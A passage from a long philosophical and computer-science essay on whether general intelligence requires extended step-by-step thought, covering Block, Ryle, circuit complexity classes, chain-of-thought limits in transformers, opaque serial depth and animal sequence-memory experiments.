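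He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds, less persuasively, that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. The first reply is fair, but it means that the impossibility of building the table can't support the conceptual reading of the premise any more than it can rescue behaviourism as a definition.

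The size of the table also matters, however, to whether computers can pass the Turing test. Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that because the table is finite, a computer could in principle hold any conversation a person could. Anyone who thinks computers will never pass the test must therefore argue that they would need too much time or memory, not that the task is uncomputable. According to *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), a machine with enough memory can reduce its computing or inferring to a minimum.

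Aaronson also reports a reply that several writers had given to John Searle, a philosopher who argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. They accepted that a giant table would understand nothing, but said this was irrelevant because no such table could exist. A program small enough to exist would need some other way to produce sensible replies, and the best explanation of its success would be that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. On this view, a compact program would have a mind even if it gave exactly the same replies as a mindless table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

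The idea improves on Block's "richness" because it explains why richer processing would be needed, not just why it seems better. It also comes closer to the premise, since a program that cannot store every answer has to work some of them out. But being compact is different from working step by step, since a compact program might need only a few steps, with many parts operating in parallel. Aaronson says that complexity theorists are far from proving any interesting minimum for the time or memory needed to pass the Turing test.

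Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, proposed to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that Dennett was conceding that inner processing matters. He also called the proposal ad hoc, because other unintelligent machines, such as the computer that calculates the movements of particles, might also respond sensibly without an explosive search. Finally, he argued that some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but that people might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether, because human brains may also rely on methods that would fail on much longer tasks. A definition of intelligence that required unlimited trains of thought might exclude people for the same reason.

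### Ryle's regress

The main philosophical opposition to the premise comes from people who think that intelligence shows itself first in action, and that thinking things through is only one of the things intelligent beings do. Gilbert Ryle made the classic case in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His target was the belief that to do something intelligently is to do two things: first think about how to do it, then carry out the plan. He argued that this belief leads to an infinite regress:

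1. Suppose that every intelligent action requires prior thinking about how to act.
2. Thinking is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. Stupid thinking would not make the action intelligent, so the prior thinking must be intelligent.
4. By the first step, that thinking requires still earlier thinking, which must also be intelligent, and so on without end.
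5. Nobody could finish an infinite series of thoughts before acting, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject Ryle's regress argument. They argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. To know how to ride a bicycle, for example, is to know that a particular method is a way to ride one. On their reading, Ryle assumes that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it, and that anyone who uses knowledge of a fact first contemplates that fact. If knowing how were knowledge of a fact, every action would then require an act of contemplation, which would require another, and so on.

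Their answer depends on what counts as an action. The first premise is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how. The regress therefore continues only if contemplating a fact is also an intentional action. But people constantly use what they know without deliberately contemplating it, as when someone opens a familiar door while talking. If contemplation can instead simply happen, like digestion, the second premise may be true, but the first no longer applies to contemplation, and the regress stops. In the summary given by a set of course notes, *stanley and williamson*, no consistent interpretation of the two premises sustains a regress.

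Not everyone accepts that the regress can be stopped. In *Against Intellectualism* (2005), Alva Noë declines to defend Ryle's version of the regress argument but suspects that a similar one succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that the regress returns wherever a philosopher tries to stop it. Even if grasping a fact just happens, a person can grasp it well or badly, and something has to explain grasping it well.

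The premise doesn't depend on whether Ryle or Stanley and Williamson are right. On Ryle's view, some intelligent acts have no thinking before them, and on Stanley and Williamson's, people can act on their knowledge without deliberately thinking about it. Either way, intelligence does not require constant deliberation, and the premise does not imply that it does.

Ryle's argument weakens one argument for the conceptual reading. If actions were intelligent only because of the thinking behind them, intelligence would belong to the thinking, and it would be natural to make thinking part of its definition. Ryle's reasoning also applies within a train of thought. A mathematician who had to think through how to take each step before taking it would never take the first one. A long argument is therefore made of steps that the thinker can take without first working out how, and taking them well already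 requires some intelligence.

### Experts and robots

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, made a related argument based on how people acquire skills. He and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow explicit rules, while experts see what a situation calls for and usually respond without deliberating. A learner driver may change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and would often struggle to state a rule. On this account, much of what AI researchers were trying to program as reasoning was the behaviour of beginners.

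Dreyfus's experts have the capacity for extended thought but mostly don't use it. He accepted that they deliberate when a decision is important and they have time, though he thought they do so by examining their intuitions rather than calculating from rules. To turn his account into a counterexample, one would have to imagine a being that was expert at everything and had never been able to deliberate. Such a being seems conceivable, but it is very different from the experts he described, who began by following rules and become something like beginners again when a problem is unfamiliar enough.

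Rodney Brooks went further by building robots that lacked the capacity. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots, called Creatures, that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several independent processes in parallel that connected perception directly to action, with no central system to build a model of the room and plan a route through it. In a robot like this, one process might steer away from obstacles while another made it wander, and together they would carry it across a crowded room without a plan.

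Brooks defended this way of building robots partly on evolutionary grounds. According to a summary of *Intelligence Without Representation*, he argued that the abilities to move, perceive and survive took 3.5 billion years to evolve, whereas expert knowledge is only a few thousand years old. He inferred that the older abilities were the hard part.

These robots show competence without planning, but crossing an office is a narrow competence. They would refute the conceptual reading only if they were generally intelligent, and Brooks did not claim that they were. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes him as saying that human-level intelligence was still too complex and too little understood for anyone to divide it into the right parts. He called representation the wrong starting point for the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems, which leaves room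 for a smaller part that plans. The time evolution took to produce an ability is also a doubtful guide to its importance, since abilities that arrived late may still be what makes human intelligence general.

### Whether the conceptual reading survives

None of these critics describes something that is both generally intelligent and unable to think at length, so their objections do not refute the conceptual reading. A different kind of case gives it more trouble. Suppose some of Block's Martians take in a mathematical problem as people take in a face. They learn from experience, apply general principles to new problems and understand why their answers are right, but they do this through an enormous number of parallel processes, with only a handful of steps that each depend on the one before. They see almost at once nearly everything that people work out in an afternoon, but they cannot work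 out any answer they don't see that quickly.

It would be strange to say that these Martians were not generally intelligent. Thomas Aquinas held a similar view of angels in the thirteenth century. He thought that they see the conclusion in the premises, without having to reason from one to the other, and that this makes their intellects superior to human ones. He was not misusing the word "intellect", whether or not angels exist.

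A defender of the conceptual reading could reply that the description hides a contradiction, because understanding *why* an answer is right may require working through the steps. That is possible, but it needs an argument. Block's table already shows that, given unlimited memory, a machine needs very few dependent steps to answer any question up to a fixed length. The table lacks understanding, but nobody has shown that anything that answers in so few steps must lack it too. Intuitions about imaginary minds, including the Martians, are admittedly weak evidence, and Block himself warns that they are too easy to manipulate to stand on their own.

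Thinking in steps is probably not part of what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence, although anyone could still define the term that way. The Martian example is a much weaker objection to the claim that general intelligence requires thinking in steps in practice, because the Martians' brains might have to be larger than the universe.

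## Problems that have to be solved one step after another

A mind that reaches every answer in a handful of steps may be conceivable, but the practical reading of the premise is only about minds that somebody could build. Computer scientists have spent decades working out when extra hardware can replace extra steps, and their results give the practical reading its best formal support. The argument goes like this:

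1. Some problems have great serial depth, so most of the work has to wait for earlier results, however many processors share it.
2. The only known way to avoid the waiting is to use an amount of hardware that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which nobody could build.
3. A general intelligence has to be able to solve some of these problems.
4. So any general intelligence that somebody could build has to be able to take many dependent steps.

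Most experts believe the first claim, but nobody has proved it. The third claim is not mathematical and is harder to defend.

### Numbers, shuffles and circuits

Adding up 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 additions, each of which has to wait for the one before it. A large enough team can finish much faster by adding the numbers in pairs. In the first round it adds 512 pairs at once, in the second it adds the results in 256 pairs, and after ten rounds one number is left. Doubling the list adds one more round, so a million numbers take 20 rounds.

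Majority gates can reduce the number of rounds further. A majority gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if more than half of them are yes. Circuits that combine majority gates with AND, OR and NOT gates can add up a list of any length in the same small number of rounds. Addition is therefore in TC0, the class of problems that such circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square.

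Suppose somebody lays five cards in a row and reads out a long list of shuffles, such as "swap the first card with the third". The problem is to say where each card ends up. Working in pairs helps here too, because two shuffles in a row always amount to a single shuffle, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 shuffles. But nobody has found a way to solve the problem in a fixed number of rounds with a polynomial number of gates, even with majority gates. Four cards would be easier, because shuffles of four cards can be broken down into layers of simple counting, which is impossible for five. A table of answers would avoid the rounds, but it would be far too big to build. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so a table for a list of only 40 shuffles would need 120^40 entries, or about 10^83.

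The shuffling problem belongs to NC, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial number of gates in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square is about 400, so parallel hardware can greatly speed up these problems. Shuffling needs a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm itself, so it falls in a part of NC called NC1.

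The last example is a diagram of logic gates with the inputs filled in, and the problem is to find the output of the final gate. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, which takes a thousand steps if a thousand of them form a chain. Working in pairs no longer helps. It helped with shuffles because someone can combine the second half of the list into one shuffle without knowing what order the cards will be in, but the second half of a circuit has no such short summary. If 100 wires lead into it, they can carry 2^100 combinations of signals, and the output may depend on which one arrives.

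An ordinary computer can still evaluate a circuit in a polynomial number of steps, which puts the problem in the class P. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that every other problem in P can be converted, with little computation, into a circuit to evaluate. Computer scientists call problems with this property P-complete. If parallel computing could greatly speed up circuit evaluation, it could do the same for everything in P, and the classes NC and P would be the same. Most computer scientists doubt that such a speedup is possible.

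### One forward pass and many

Almost all current language models use a kind of network called a transformer. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, and each step needed the internal state left by the previous one. Transformers read all the tokens at once, which makes them much faster to train. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a transformer with 96 layers can process a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 consecutive steps, one per layer, but needs 3,145,728 steps to write a text of the same length one token at a time.

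Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in a single forward pass. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no such transformer can track five cards through arbitrarily long lists of shuffles in one pass, let alone evaluate every circuit.

A chain of thought removes this limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The model can write down the output of one gate at a time, looking back at what it wrote for the gates that feed into it. Each token takes only a shallow computation, but the model can keep writing until it has covered every gate. In experiments on shuffles, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation,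 writing out the steps made transformers far more accurate, especially those with few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain of thought adds little to a transformer's power if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a chain probably would not let a transformer determine whether someone could drive between two places on an arbitrary map of one-way streets. A chain that grows in proportion to the input adds significant power.

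*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves why short chains add so little. If the model chooses each symbol from a fixed alphabet and the chain has logarithmic length, the number of possible chains is only polynomial. A parallel machine can list them all, check every symbol of every chain at once to see whether it follows correctly from the ones before, and accept if any valid chain ends in yes. This takes only two more layers of gates than checking a single symbol. But a polynomial number can still be impossibly large, so even a short chain of thought may be impossible to replace in practice. For chains of length 20, there are about a million possibilities with an alphabet of two symbols and about 10^94 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

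A forward pass also cannot run longer when a question turns out to be hard. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what earlier steps have found. Its claim that a single pass contains no sequential steps is too strong, since each layer uses the results of the layer below. But the number of layers is fixed in advance, so the pass ends whether or not the search has succeeded. A rule that always allows exactly five written steps has the same problem. A chain of thought of variable length therefore allows a model to take more steps and also to decide when to stop, which is part of self-direction.

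### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that these limits matter well beyond artificial puzzles. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing power. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and they propose that this is true of four families of problems: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

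There is a strong case that predicting cellular automata and predicting collisions both have to be done step by step. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. In one called Rule 110, eight simple rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Mathematicians have shown that Rule 110 is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for every kind of computation. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of colliding billiard balls, so the same reasoning applies to predicting collisions.

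The case that mathematical questions have to be solved step by step is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that the quantities in a school arithmetic problem form a graph of dependencies, much like a circuit, and they suggest that such a problem is probably inherently serial. But a long sum also looks like a chain in which each total depends on the last, and it can be done in far fewer sequential steps with a shortcut. Real school problems also rarely take more than a few steps.

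They also cite an experiment on controlling simulated bodies. On the most complex of three tasks, moving a humanoid figure, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. This shows that depth can help more than width, though eight layers still allow only a few steps in sequence.

#### Decisions that need long computation

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about decisions, assuming that NC differs from P. The theorem uses a family of games in which a player sees two circuits. One is an arbitrary arrangement of AND and OR gates with its inputs filled in. The other is a plain chain of gates that all output 1. The player first selects a gate from one circuit, which removes the other circuit from the game, and can then select more gates. The final score is the depth of the deepest selected gate if every selected gate outputs 1, and zero otherwise.

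To make a good first move, the player needs to know roughly how deep the deepest 1 in the arbitrary circuit lies. Somebody could therefore estimate that depth by running many copies of a good player at once, giving each the same circuit but a chain of a different length (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The length at which the player switches from the circuit to the chain would roughly match the depth. But Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. So if NC differs from P, no fast parallel method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible score in all of these games, however small the fraction.

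This is the closest anyone has come to proving that good decisions require many steps, and it is more useful than a result about exact answers because it also rules out good approximations. But it concerns games that the theorists designed to be difficult. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some applications can tolerate terrible results in rare cases. They also note that a long serial process of learning might discover a good policy, which somebody could then compress into one that acts quickly. This second possibility matters for the premise because a system might owe its intelligence to a long computation during training, or to millions of years of evolution, without being able to carry out a long train of thought itself.

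#### Steps that add no depth

The number of steps a system takes is a poor guide to whether it is following an extended train of thought. Many image generators, for example, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC0 and does its job well enough, a diffusion model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps, at least when the complexity of the answer does not grow with the size of the problem. In practice, image quality levels off after about 300 steps, and models that estimate distances in a photograph do about as well with 5 steps as with 100.

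### How much a model can do between words

The theorems about TC0 describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not give a number for any actual model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to get one, using a measure called opaque serial depth. The argument for reading a model's reasoning depends on this quantity.

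They first define the depth of a network as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose number of gates is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Each gate performs one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or picking the larger. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. The limit on size excludes giant tables of answers like the one in Block's machine, which would make almost any long computation look shallow.

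They then mark the points in a model's computation that people can interpret, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest computation between those points. They illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a number (one step) and replaces the result with zero if it is negative (one step), which makes two.
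- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by numbers (one step), adds them in pairs (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step), which makes four.
- The output unit multiplies its four inputs by numbers (one step) and adds them in pairs (two steps), which makes three.

The total is nine, so the network's depth is at most nine. It might be less, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps.

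They calculate that Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters, has a depth of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. The depth is 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. This is also only an upper bound, because finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible and they instead measured one that works. An automatic version of their method gives 14,856 for the same model because it misses some ways to combine operations.

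Each of the 11,662 steps that Gemma can take between one word and the next is a single arithmetic operation, and a model may need hundreds of them for anything a person would recognise as a step in reasoning. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for counting thoughts. In a transformer, opaque depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but in a recurrent network it grows in direct proportion. If a model kept its chain of thought in a form that nobody could read, its opaque depth would grow with every step of the chain. If it also had a permanent unreadable memory, its opaque depth would have no fixed limit.

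### What nobody has proved

Most of this depends on two conjectures. The argument that circuit evaluation and the games need many steps depends on P being larger than NC, and the argument that one forward pass cannot handle shuffles depends on NC1 being larger than TC0. The proof in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on a gap between constant depth and logarithmic depth, which the paper describes as widely believed but unproven. No one has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem in P, in which case a fixed number of rounds would be enough for all of them.

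Proofs of this kind are rare because they have to rule out every possible method, including those that nobody has thought of. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), Michael Sipser, who spent years on the related question of whether P differs from NP, said, "There's no road map." (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them.)

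The experts' confidence is evidence, but events in late 2026 showed that it can be misplaced. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case, on which hundreds of studies had relied. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that three researchers central to the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review.

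Another conjecture about computational difficulty may have been proved. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. Anthropic's proof passed an external computer check, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, there was not yet any record of a thorough review by human mathematicians. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes another claim, also unconfirmed, about the minimum number of gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates. That result would be a major advance, but it concerns the number of gates, not the number of rounds. None of these claims would settle whether P differs from NC or whether TC0 differs from NC1.

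Some limits on transformers do not depend on conjectures. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC0, the version of TC0 without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long list contains an odd number of 1s. But this shows only that such a transformer is bad at counting, because circuits with majority gates can do the task in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is.

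Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a result closer to the premise in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), also without relying on any unproven conjecture. Their task is to follow a chain of lookups, such as finding Ann's manager, then that person's home town, then that town's mayor, using tables supplied in the input. They showed that a transformer with L layers that reads from left to right, as most language models do, can carry out L such lookups in one pass only if its width grows as some power of the input's length. With one more layer, it needs exponentially less width, and a chain of thought also makes the task much easier.

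This proves that layers can matter more than width, but only for one kind of network, not for parallel machines in general. Chen, Peng and Wu describe a task that is hard for transformers that read from left to right but easy for a much shallower one that can look in both directions. The theorem also allows a network with L layers to do L lookups, but requires it to become wider as the text gets longer.

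### From hard problems to general intelligence

General intelligence might not need many dependent steps even if all the conjectures are true, because a general intelligence may never have to solve an inherently serial problem exactly, in its hardest cases, or without help.

People often manage without exact solutions. Nobody can follow every molecule in a sealed tank of gas, but a student with a thermometer and a simple formula can predict how the pressure will rise as the tank warms. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may find an approximate answer good enough for practical use. Approximation does not always help, as their own games show, but it helps often enough that the complexity of the physical world alone cannot support the premise.

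The complexity classes also describe a problem's hardest cases, and how the difficulty grows as those cases get larger. Researchers are still studying how often hard problems are actually hard, according to Quanta Magazine. A system that failed on the hardest circuits might do well on nearly every circuit it was given. People also fail on hard cases, and nobody considers them less than generally intelligent because they can't work out the ten-thousandth row of Rule 110 in their heads.

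The difference between growth and actual size is especially important for transformers. Composing 131,072 five-card shuffles in pairs takes only 17 rounds, and many transformers have more layers than that. The theorem about TC0 therefore does not rule out a real model composing any list of shuffles it has room to read, although the model may never learn to do so in training. A circuit with 100,000 gates in a chain would be a much better test, because no one knows how to reduce it to a few dozen rounds.

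A system that could think only a few steps ahead might still write a short program and let an ordinary computer carry out a million steps. A defender of the premise could answer that the system and the computer together have followed the long chain. That is reasonable, but then almost any machine with access to a computer passes the test, and we no longer learn much from the premise about the system itself. People rely on similar help. Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, argues that human powers of computation grew as people found better ways to remember, from oral traditions to writing and then computers. He gives the example of a unit that can only tell whether a number is greater than zero, but can be made to count if it can store its previous results.

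To close the gap, a defender needs a kind of problem that any general intelligence must be able to solve, whose ordinary cases have great serial depth and for which an approximate answer is useless. Mathematical proof is the obvious candidate, since a proof with one false step proves nothing. But a long proof need not have great serial depth. Once a thousand-line proof is written down, a thousand assistants can check it in very little time, each comparing one line with the earlier lines it cites. The difficulty lies in finding the proof. A machine that could try every possible proof at once would not need a long train of thought, but it would need an exponential amount of hardware. Any feasible way of finding difficult proofs plausibly takes many dependent steps, but no theorem establishes this for the proofs that people find.

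The human brain also does a lot in very few sequential steps. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people can perform complicated acts, such as recognising and naming an object, in a few hundred milliseconds. If each neural step takes five milliseconds and the whole act takes half a second, there is time for only 100 steps in sequence. The brain must therefore do most of the work of recognising a face or understanding a short sentence in parallel, using billions of neurons.

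The estimate is rough, and a neural step differs from a step in a logic circuit because a single neuron can combine signals from thousands of others. But the estimate is still good evidence that much intelligent behaviour needs little serial depth. It is much weaker evidence about slow thinking. At five milliseconds a step, a mathematician who works on a proof for four hours has time for nearly three million sequential steps, and we cannot tell from the speed of neurons how many of them the proof needs.

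## What human and animal abilities can show

People can follow extended trains of thought, and they are the only minds that nearly everyone accepts as generally intelligent, so it is natural to suspect a connection. Findings about humans and animals bear in several ways on whether general intelligence requires this ability, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

### Four kinds of evidence

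The simplest evidence is that humans have both general intelligence and the capacity for extended thought. This shows that one mind can have both, and that a brain of about 1.4 kilograms is enough, but not that either requires the other. Every generally intelligent being we know of also has a liver, but that doesn't show that an intelligent machine would need one.

A correlation across people would be better evidence. If people who can follow longer trains of thought also do better at many other kinds of task, the abilities may be related, and psychologists have measured many such relationships. But something else, such as schooling or good health, might cause both. A correlation also compares people who have more of an ability with people who have less, whereas the premise is about minds that lack it.

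Even a perfect correlation would not establish the practical reading. No person can lift a heavy load without muscles, but a crane can. Similarly, people might need long trains of thought because their neurons are slow or because evolution happened to build them that way, and a machine need not share either limitation. Extending the finding to machines would require explaining why people need extended thought and showing that the explanation applies to every machine anyone could build.

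A counterexample is much more powerful than a correlation, because the premise allows no exceptions. A single generally intelligent person who couldn't follow an extended train of thought would refute every reading of the premise, even if intelligence and this capacity were strongly correlated in everyone else. A generally intelligent machine without the capacity would refute the practical reading but not the human reading.

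Patients with brain injuries are the obvious place to look for general intelligence without the capacity to follow a long train of thought, but a convincing case is hard to establish. The patient must be unable to follow a long train of thought, not just slow or easily tired. The tests of general intelligence must include unfamiliar problems, because someone who lost the capacity at fifty might rely for years on what they had already worked out. The tests also can't consist of long problems, because the patient would be certain to fail. But if the tests leave out long problems, anyone who thinks general intelligence requires this capacity can object that they leave out part of general intelligence.

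Comparisons between species have the same weakness as correlations, and they involve fewer cases that differ in more ways. Humans have larger brains than most animals, as well as language, skilful hands, long childhoods and schools. Their ability to reason at length could be a cause of their versatility, a result of it, or neither. It is also hard to tell whether an animal that fails a test lacks the ability or did not understand what the experimenter wanted.

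### People who are not concentrating

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) read samples of text by GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had just announced. They looked like ordinary news stories, fantasy novels and student essays when she skimmed them, but she found absurdities when she concentrated. In one sample, a herd of unicorns is named after its distinctive horn, but each unicorn has four horns. In another, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing odd in the samples even when asked to look for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

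The essay's title overstates what this evidence shows. Constantin could spot the mistakes as soon as she paid attention, so she had the capacity but wasn't using it. Her evidence also has little to do with long trains of thought, because a reader only has to compare two neighbouring sentences to notice that an animal described as having one horn now has four. Skimming readers miss such contradictions, which shows how much people do without careful thought, but not what they could do if they were incapable of it.

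In the comments under the essay, Constantin came closer to the premise, saying that arithmetic and the ability to follow chains of argument are central to what distinguishes humans from almost all other mammals. By arithmetic she meant skills such as adding fractions, which she said public school teachers generally cannot do. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most could not solve a simple maths problem.

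It is hard to call an ability central to being human if so many adults lack it. One commenter argued that most people treat maths as an isolated skill and reason about the rest of life informally, so failing a maths test is weak evidence about their general intelligence. This is plausible, since someone who cannot add fractions may still be able to organise a wedding. Other commenters said they could usually tell how intelligent someone was from conversation. Constantin conceded that she had probably assumed her experience was more universal than it is, and suggested that these people ask more probing questions than she does. Another reader found GPT-2's text incoherent in a way that human writing online rarely is, which suggests that people keep track of what they are saying even when they aren't trying hard.

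Machine text has improved a great deal since 2019, when Constantin thought explicit reasoning was still generally beyond machine learning. Reasoning models now work through intermediate steps before they answer, and current models rarely make mistakes like giving a unicorn the wrong number of horns. Their remaining mistakes are more often false statements that fit the surrounding text, so a reader may have to check the facts as well as concentrate. Text from newer models therefore no longer works as a test of whether a reader is paying attention, as GPT-2's did.

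### Memory for order

Researchers can't give a rat a chain of argument to follow, so they have tested whether animals remember the order in which things happened, a simpler ability that long reasoning might depend on.

*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one experiment, pigeons could get food by pecking after one sequence of two lights but not after the other three possible sequences. They needed about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85% accuracy. When Ghirlanda and colleagues gave people the same task, the people passed 95% within 25 trials. Finches needed 300 to 800 trials per sequence to learn to tell apart sequences of sounds that people learned to tell apart in six to eight trials, even when the sounds were syllables of finch song. On another task, macaques reached 70% accuracy after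 400 trials, while people reached 90% after 30.

The animals' mistakes follow a pattern, which Ghirlanda and colleagues explain with a model in which animals do not store order at all. Each stimulus leaves a trace in memory that rises towards 1 while the stimulus is present and falls towards 0 while it is absent. Suppose that a light's trace covers 80% of the remaining distance to 1 while the light is on, and halves while the other light is on. After red then green, the red trace is 0.4 and the green trace is 0.8. If each pair of traces is a point on a graph, the other sequences lie at these distances from red-green:

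| Sequence | Red trace | Green trace | Distance from red-green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Green, red | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Red, red | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

One assumption of the model is that sequences are harder to tell apart when the points representing them are closer together. Red-green should therefore be hardest to distinguish from green-green, easier from green-red, and easiest from red-red. Pigeons and dogs showed this pattern in experiments. People find all three distinctions about equally easy, as one would expect if they remember the order itself.

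Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9%. However, Ghirlanda and colleagues chose the rates at which traces rise and fall separately for each experiment, which makes a good fit easier. Watanabe and Tsuji also point out in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (2026) that the review did not test the model against explicit alternatives, such as rule learning, within individual species.

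The 2017 review included no experiments on apes. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which four bonobos had to distinguish the sequence blue-yellow from yellow-blue, blue-blue and yellow-yellow. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos were still performing at about chance. Five students learned the same task in about 22 trials.

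#### Not remembering, or not realising

A bonobo watching coloured screens has no particular reason to think their order matters. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, argue that such tasks confuse the ability to remember a sequence with the inclination to look for one. They designed a task in which order has a visible effect. An experimenter drops two items into an upright, opaque tube. If a ball of paper goes in first, it blocks the tube, and a reward dropped in next stays in the tube. If the reward goes in first, it falls through into a box and is lost. The participant should point to the tube only after seeing paper and then reward. In a second version, the reward comes from a separate box, so the order still predicts the reward but no longer causes it.

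Adults were right 81% of the time in the causal version and 69% in the other. Children aged 3 to 11 averaged 78% and 52%. The 3-year-olds did about equally badly at both, those aged 4 to 10 did better at the causal one, and only the 11-year-olds did well at both. One chimpanzee mastered the causal version, after 324 trials. No chimpanzee completed the other version, so the experiment can't show whether the causal story helped the apes.

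Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, replied that the apes and monkeys had struggled again, and that fading memory traces might account for their performance. They are right that a single successful chimpanzee is weak evidence. The children's results are a more serious problem for their argument. Eight-year-olds can surely remember which of two things came first, yet they did badly when the order had no obvious point, so poor results on this kind of task can come from failing to notice that order matters. But the children had only 12 test trials, while each bonobo had more than 2,000, so failing to notice probably explains only part of the gap.

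Some animals may handle order well in only one domain. In an earlier study, five of six budgerigars learned to distinguish patterns of sounds such as XYX from XXY, and then recognised the same patterns in new sounds. When Watanabe and Tsuji used pictures instead, two of their four budgerigars failed the basic training after more than 10,000 trials, and the only bird to finish did not recognise the patterns in new pictures. Eight of ten students learned the task, in 28.5 trials on average, and made no mistakes with new pictures. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, doubt even the earlier success, because the birds were still rewarded for correct answers to the new sounds and could have been learning during the test.

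Humans seem to remember arbitrary sequences far better than other animals do. This supports the premise only weakly, because remembering an order is different from following an extended train of thought. For example, someone adding up a long column of figures follows a chain in which each step depends on the last, but only has to remember the latest total.

### Planning in apes and ravens

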